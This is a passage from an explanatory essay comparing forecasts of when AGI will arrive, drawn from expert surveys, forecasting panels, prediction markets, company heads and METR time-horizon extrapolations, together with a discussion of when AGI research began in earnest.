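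Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement, so 2073 doesn't replace 2047 as the correct answer. He is much more confident that analysts should show how much respondents disagree. In his pooled results, the middle half of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, while a quarter put it below 1% and a quarter above 60%. The narrow band around the curve in the published graphs shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. The band would shrink further if more people replied, even if they disagreed just as much.

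### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labor as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any job, somebody could build a machine to do it better and more cheaply than a person. Both questions exclude things for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

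An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply could presumably do the whole job. Full automation should therefore arrive with HLMI or very soon afterwards, but the forecast dates for the two were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for occupations, so the gap could arise without any respondent contradicting himself.

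Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The need for deployment would explain a long delay, but the survey question tells respondents to ignore it. Some may have considered it anyway, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause and mention two other differences between the questions. The first is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", which makes 2047 a conditional forecast. That difference can't explain much of the gap. In Adamczewski's rerun, the chance of full automation is just under 20% in 2047, when the chance of HLMI is 50%. If the missing assumption explained the whole gap, researchers would have to assign at least a 60% chance to a disruption bad enough to prevent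 full automation by then, which seems far too pessimistic.

The other difference is more promising. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. They had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, whereas someone asked about "every task" could answer without picturing any specific task. It isn't obvious which group gave the better forecast. Thinking about hard cases makes sense when the question covers every occupation, but people may be too quick to assume that a machine could never do a job if they can't imagine how it would.

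The raw answers about occupations are further apart than the headline date suggests. In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave even odds of full automation within 70 years, or by 2093. In the fixed-years half, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. The 2016 survey also asked the fixed-probabilities question, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 100 years for even odds and 200 years for a 90% chance. By 2023, the median answer for a 90% chance had fallen to 100 years.

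People who quote a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave a date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for occupations. He pools the two questions partly because readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do. But a pooled date hides the survey's most useful finding, that researchers don't have a stable opinion about when machines will be able to do everything.

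HLMI also covers physical work, and one of the survey's tasks is installing the wiring in a house. AGI defined only by cognitive tasks could therefore arrive decades before HLMI.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

The surveys ask what would follow HLMI, but not when a singularity would occur. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The figures for a dramatic rise in the pace of technological progress were 20% and 80%.

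AI Impacts also described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly right. That doesn't imply that the singularity would come in the same year as HLMI. If the chance of a rapid jump is the same whenever HLMI arrives, multiplying the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 by the 10% chance that vastly superhuman machines follow within two years gives about a 5% chance of both.

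### A panel that predicts its own verdict

Unlike AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month it puts new questions to AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people answer each time, so the institute can tell whether they have changed their minds.

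The panel's ratings of how important AI will be by 2040 rose slightly between mid-2025 and the eighth wave of questions, in April and May 2026. The panel used a scale from the journalist Nate Silver, on which a technology of the century, such as electricity, is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

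The eighth wave also asked about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined by comparison with 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts' dates all assume that this happens. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that assumption |
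|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, this happens around 2057 if the probability rises steadily between those years. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore gives a date about seven years too early.

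These figures are approximate because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. Suppose one expert, Ana, gives a 90% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Ben gives 80% and 20%, and Chloe gives 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But their individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 45%, 16% and 27%, so the true median is 27%. The error disappears if the experts who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. This is probably close to the truth, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

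The institute's summary also contains two definitions. A footnote describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" at nearly all non-physical work. Beating the best tax lawyer alive is much harder than beating one at the 90th percentile. The panel more likely used the longer definition, since it specifies the percentile, the share of tasks and the cost. If the panel used the footnote's definition, its dates are for something closer to superintelligence, and it would presumably expect AGI in the ordinary sense earlier.

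The panel is forecasting its own verdict, so an expert who expects AGI by 2045 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2050. The panel will also have different members by then, and nobody knows how they will interpret "every occupation". The method's great advantage is that the institute can settle the question by holding a vote.

Questions like this are easy to misreport, and the institute misreported one from its first wave. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to the end of 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would say that each scenario was the closest match to reality. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, said the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. Critics pointed out that experts had predicted a share of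 votes rather than the scenario's probability. The institute changed its text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference matters. An expert might be certain that AI in 2030 will be somewhat better than the moderate scenario and well short of the rapid one. He could then expect 77% of the panel to vote for moderate and 23% for rapid, while giving no chance to the prize-worthy novels and the cures. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) also objected to limiting people to three scenarios. The options can influence what people consider reasonable, and Bouchard recalls a case from 2023 in which different wording changed an estimate of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

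The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the first problem because respondents estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree, which is a yes-or-no event.

Medians also don't show how much the panel disagrees. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the total variation comes from uncertainty within each expert's forecasts, and the other half comes from disagreement between experts. If 2039 to 2065 is the range that a typical expert gave, it reflects only the uncertainty within that expert's forecast, and the range of views across the whole panel is wider.

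### Do AI researchers know when AGI will come?

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". A person can be excellent at improving image recognition without having any special insight into how machines might replace plumbers or how fast companies will build computers. Also, only about 10% of respondents told AI Impacts that they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

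AI Impacts replies that governments already rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide to regulate it or speed it up, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be present when the decision is made. Researchers also know which methods are failing and which problems have recently become easy. This is a good argument for surveying them, and AI Impacts claims no more than that, describing the results as rough estimates.

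Researchers' knowledge should help most with questions about specific tasks in the near future, and least with a question about every occupation on Earth. The framing effects fit this, because if researchers had worked out a date from what they know, it wouldn't be twice as far away when they were asked for a probability instead of a year.

Skilled forecasters and experts gave similar dates in the eighth wave of LEAP. The median respondent in each group gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Question wording made a larger difference in the AI Impacts survey, where asking for probabilities instead of years moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69. The two groups in LEAP may agree partly because they read the same news and forecasts, so one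 doesn't independently confirm the other. Todd found that both had underestimated AI's progress over the eighteen months to October 2026.

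## Which forecasters give which dates, and how their forecasts have done

Betting sites, a few professional AI forecasters, and the heads of AI companies give dates for AGI that range from 2027 to several decades from now. Failed forecasts of AGI have so far been too early, while recent forecasts of what AI would do within a year or two have more often been too late than too early. It isn't obvious which record should count for more.

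### Markets

In February 2025, Barnett's Metaculus question about "general" AI had a median forecast of April 2030. The crowd gave a 25% chance of such a system by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. Eight months later, the estimate on Barnett's page was October 2033, although AI had improved a good deal since February.

Forecasts on the companion question about "weakly general" AI also moved later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020. By October 2025 the median was August 2027. Part of that delay may have little to do with AI, because Metaculus can't settle the question until somebody runs a Turing test that meets the standard of a contest that no longer exists.

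Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a copy of Barnett's question on general AI. In April 2026 the expected year on that question was 2036. This figure is a mean, not a median, and few people had traded on the question.

Kalshi traders bet real money on whether OpenAI will announce that it has attained AGI, so they have to forecast what the company will choose to say. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a trading page for the market, showed prices in spring 2026 that implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. In September, Greg Brockman said that AGI was here and then described it as more of an idea about OpenAI's mission, so both sides of the bet could cite his remarks.

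### The AI Futures Project

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might take over programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. That year was the team's mode, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were later, though many readers took 2027 for their expected date. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still give it less than a 20% chance.

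When the team published new medians around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that it had put off the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* pointed out that they had compared an old mode with a new median. It also listed the past AGI medians of Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who both mean by AGI an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

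| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The 2018 figure is reconstructed from a 30% chance that Kokotajlo gave for 2040. Lifland chose 2060 partly because he suspected that people who worry about AI tend to expect it early. In 2022 he moved his date ten years earlier, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

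Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates aren't independent. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because he was convinced by an argument that Lifland was developing with another researcher. Other forecasters changed their dates at about the same times. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, while the Metaculus crowd, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because so many of them follow the same news and each other.

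The April dates in the table come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than either man expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave full ranges for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This milestone arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. All three forecasters gave it a 10% chance by the middle of 2027, and their medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030. Their 90% dates were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland, a spread of forty years among colleagues who share a model and most of their evidence.

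Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, although they argue in the same post that companies should slow it down.

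Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

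When an observation is that unlikely under a model, either the observation or the model may be wrong. At the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would justify a much smaller revision. The team has other evidence, including several simple extrapolations that give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but its case for 2027 depends heavily on a rough guess about one company's pace.

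### Company heads and sceptics

By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably come during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said it would arrive just after 2030.

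Anthropic's official date is the earliest. The company predicts "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, which Amodei has described as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but thought it unlikely to come true. The prediction has a few months left. Anthropic could make a good case that it is coming true in mathematics, but a much weaker one elsewhere, since in November no model fully met Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee on any task.

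AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five and marked one as correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

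Todd judges company heads less harshly. He concludes that they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who stretched their "six months" to six to eighteen months would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible, because a forecast that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but a small error to Todd. The size of the error matters more to someone deciding between 2030 and 2060. Stretching "within five years" from early 2025 in the same proportion would give a range from 2030 to 2040, though nobody has shown that a correction for months also works for years.

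Some sceptics give late dates. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* uses him as an example of someone who can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late, because he thinks the scores are a poor guide to it. Other sceptics give no date for AGI. Gary Marcus has bet that AI won't achieve certain things by the end of 2027, and Alison Gopnik thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence. Nobody can check a sceptic's date if she never gave one, but that isn't evidence that she is right.

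| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2025 | One system passes a hard Turing test, two exams and a model-building task | Median of October 2033 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | The same | Mean of 2036 |
| Kalshi | Spring 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 44% before 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
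| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| Hassabis | May 2025 | AGI | Just after 2030 |
| Erdil | 2025 | AGI | Several decades away |

### Dates that have already passed

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted. None of these machines existed by the dates given.

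Two other forecasts are still open. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005, which it did not, or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045, and has kept both dates for more than twenty years. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. Most researchers once thought 2029 was far too early, but some of the forecasters in the table now expect AGI before then.

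In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, and more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A common explanation is that twenty years is close enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it.

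The paper also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in 2016 that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had taken to mark experts recorded how a person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. They acknowledged the mistake, which didn't affect the 15-to-25-year pattern. That pattern has its own weakness, because the collection contains only people who chose to publish a date, and people who expect AI in three hundred years seldom do.

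The pattern also fits recent forecasts badly. If people always answered "twenty years", their dates would move a year later every year. Instead, Kokotajlo's median went from 52 years away in 2018 to about three years away in April 2026, and the AI Impacts date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between two surveys.

A simpler reason explains why the failed forecasts of the 1960s were all too early. Until AGI exists, a forecast of it can fail only by being too early. A 1965 forecast of AGI in 1985 has already failed, but a forecast of AGI in 2060 can't fail that way until 2060 has passed. Simon's mistake shows that a brilliant and well-informed person can be wrong by decades, but not that forecasters in general lean towards early dates.

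### The tournament of 2022

Superforecasters gave some of the latest dates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Nobody could check answers about 2060, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

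The superforecasters and experts estimated when a system would meet most of Metaculus's requirements for general AI, leaving out the one to assemble a model Ferrari. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

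Persuasion during the tournament brought only the superforecasters closer to agreement on when advanced AI would arrive. The spread of their median dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' median dates grew by 35%, though only nine experts answered.

The superforecasters' answers also changed a lot with the wording. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would exist by 2070. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so at least some of them must have contradicted themselves.

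The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

### Forecasts that reality overtook

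Several later forecasts of specific milestones have done no better:

| What people forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | The same | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | The same | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | The same | $16 billion | $30 billion |
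| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a Millennium-type problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Epoch AI analysed the forecasts of 421 volunteers, who came mostly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. They were a little too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and much too low for revenue and for Cybench, which tests cybersecurity.

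The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did worse on FrontierMath. Todd, a panel member, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the others, but AI passed that score a year early. He gives two reasons for his errors. He guessed that AI progress, which had been faster since 2024, would slow halfway back to the old trend. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

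Almost nobody foresaw how well AI would do at mathematics. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would solve a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough, but Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd's comparison is also biased, in the opposite direction from AGI forecasts. He wrote in October 2026 about several forecasts for the end of that year. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until its deadline. Anyone who scores forecasts early will therefore find more that were too cautious. The volunteers' forecasts for 2025 don't have this problem, since all of them had come due, and their record on benchmarks was much more even.

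Forecasts of wider economic effects did better. Most people on the panel expected no large change in growth or employment by now, and none has appeared. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

### From a time horizon to a date

METR's time horizon is the measure that forecasters most often extend into the future. METR has skilled people do software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to an AI. Short tasks are usually easier, so METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

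P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/b), which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon if b is 0.6. A 50% horizon of three hours means that the AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person three hours, though the AI may finish them in minutes.

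When the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel to forecast the 80% horizon on 20 April 2026, the highest was 1.5 hours. The experts and the superforecasters expected it to reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would have required the horizon to double about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. It had been growing faster than that since 2024.

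To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster needs a starting value, a doubling time and an end point. The time remaining is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(end point ÷ starting value). From 3.1 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours is log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1), or 9.3 doublings. At four months each, these take 37 months. Starting in May 2026, the results for different choices are:

| Doubling time | 8 hours | One working year | Three working years |
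|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | October 2026 | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 5.5 months | December 2026 | August 2030 | May 2031 |
| 7 months | February 2027 | October 2031 | September 2032 |

People at the AI Futures Project have used most of these inputs. The project reports that in April Kokotajlo cut two of his estimates: the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. He made the second change because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Together, the changes move the date in the table from May 2031 to June 2029.

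The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working year in June 2028 instead of June 2029, and becomes infinite in September 2029. That would be a finite-time singularity in METR's measure, but not necessarily in AI's other abilities.

The starting value is uncertain too. GPT-6 Astra came out four months after the Mythos figure, but the Chinese commentary Huxiu put its 80% horizon at only 70 minutes. Either the figures come from different tests or the best models differ greatly in reliability. Starting from 70 minutes would add 1.4 doublings, or six to ten months.

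None of the end points, including the eight-hour mark, is AGI. The panel's median expert expected AI to reach that mark by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, while every row of the table puts it before March 2027. If AI reaches it that early, the panel will have been wrong about software tasks by years, but that still wouldn't mean AI could replace the manager of an office.

By August the AI Futures Project had switched to giving most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Its team was no longer sure which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and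 puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

Uplift has a clearer end point than a time horizon does, but its starting value is harder to measure. Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it thinks was biased downwards. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and a starting value of 1.2 gives May 2029.

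### Do errors on benchmarks bring AGI closer?

It seems natural for someone who underestimated AI's progress for two years to expect AGI sooner now. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this kind of correction systematically. They estimate how fast events are moving relative to the *AI 2027* scenario, then adjust its remaining dates to match. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, their estimate of the pace was 70–90%.

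The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The team itself estimated that the uplift from AI was then only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply pointed out that the companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of schedule. The estimates of this effect went from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it within a year, perhaps because the effect is accelerating sharply, or perhaps just because it is very hard to measure. They will remain weak evidence until somebody measures the effect directly.

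How much a benchmark result should change a forecaster's AGI date depends on how likely she thought the result was under each scenario she considers. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in the early 2030s or in the 2050s, and that in the second case models will still master benchmarks one by one before then. If she had given a 94% score on FrontierMath by September 2026 a 6% chance in the first case and a 3% chance in the second, the result should raise her probability of early AGI from 50% to 67%. If she had given it a 6% chance in both cases, the result shouldn't change her probability, however much it surprised her.

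The 2025 volunteers' forecasts provide a rough test of this. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. Epoch AI found that the two groups did about equally well overall, with the later-date group very slightly ahead, a difference that could be chance. A year of results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's date for HLMI.

Benchmark scores can also rise faster than usefulness. RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, has tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas a real AI project can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. The best evidence against him is revenue, since customers have no reason to pay for a benchmark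 score. AI companies' revenue rose almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even the volunteers had expected. But customers can pay a lot for a tool even if a person still has to check its work.

The errors should matter most to people who gave late dates because they expected slow progress on things AI has now done. A researcher who put AGI in the 2060s because she didn't expect AI to solve a Millennium-type problem until 2054 has lost her main reason. Erdil still has his reason for a late date, because he never thought that success on benchmarks would bring AGI soon. He would change his mind only if AI did whole jobs that it now does in part.

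Commercial interest is another reason to treat early dates with caution, since a company that says AGI is close can attract investors and staff. Outside forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project's latest update also calls for a pause, which a date in 2027 makes more urgent. But motives don't show that a forecast is false. Company heads see their models before anyone else, and in Todd's comparison they were closer to the truth than the superforecasters, who had nothing to sell. It makes more sense to discount forecasters for the size of their past errors than for their motives.

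Those past errors were on questions that have since been resolved, but Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts with which to calibrate its methods. Better forecasters won't change that. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers don't yet know how fast that skill declines on other kinds of question. An AI asked for the date of AGI, like the superforecasters of 2022, would have an excellent record on elections and wars but no record of forecasting AGI.

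## Whether AGI research has begun in earnest

The start of AGI research ought to be easier to date than the arrival of AGI, since it may lie in the past, but the date depends on what counts as a start. Four criteria seem reasonable:

| AGI research has begun in earnest when... | Date or status |
|---|---|
| researchers state general intelligence as their aim | 1955, and again from about 2008 |
| somebody spends large sums on it | 2019 for a billion dollars, 2025 at the latest for tens of billions |
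| the work follows a method that can succeed | Unknown until a method succeeds |
| AI systems do much of the research | Already happening, to a disputed extent |

If stated aims or spending are enough to show that AGI research has begun, a forecast that it will begin around 2040 is already false. Defending the forecast requires arguing that today's research is the wrong kind, a view some well-known researchers hold.

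### Researchers who said they were aiming at it

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College for the following summer, and their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. Their aim was about as general as any stated since. They conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", and thought that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance on part of the problem in one summer.

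Most of the field later gave up on general intelligence. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, attribute this to the difficulty of the problem, which led researchers towards narrower work with more immediate uses. According to a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much. Many machine learning researchers came to avoid even the phrase "artificial intelligence".

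People who still wanted to build general intelligence started their own conference series in 2008. The second meeting, AGI-09, attracted 67 papers, according to Goertzel (2009) in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. Baum and colleagues, who studied that meeting's participants, wrote that human-level AI had been a core goal since the field began but now took up only a fraction of the field's efforts.

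DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, took up the aim with far more people. Keep the Future Human, a website that argues against building AGI, quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that Google's agreement to buy DeepMind included continuing to pursue "general AI". It also reports that OpenAI's original mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and that the company's recent documents mention building it.

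*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, written by Seth Baum for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, found 45 active projects in 30 countries in 2017, with DeepMind and OpenAI among the three largest. Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum found 72 projects in 37 countries for the same institute. Most of this 60% increase came from a wider search, which showed that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017. Thirteen of those had since stopped and fifteen new ones had appeared, so the number had hardly changed.

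A stated aim can also mean very little. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded a large group of projects that said they focused on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it. Even among the projects they counted, the largest had more than a hundred times as many staff as the smallest. The rest of the field doesn't necessarily share the aim either. According to van der Weij, only 23% of respondents to the AAAI's survey put the direct pursuit of AGI ahead of designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. But AGI research can be serious without most AI researchers taking part.

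### What the money pays for

Judging by what companies are spending, AGI research has begun in earnest. In 2019, according to Scientific American, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which OpenAI said would "support us building artificial general intelligence". Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has now committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $518 billion of computing commitments, most of which the company can't cancel.

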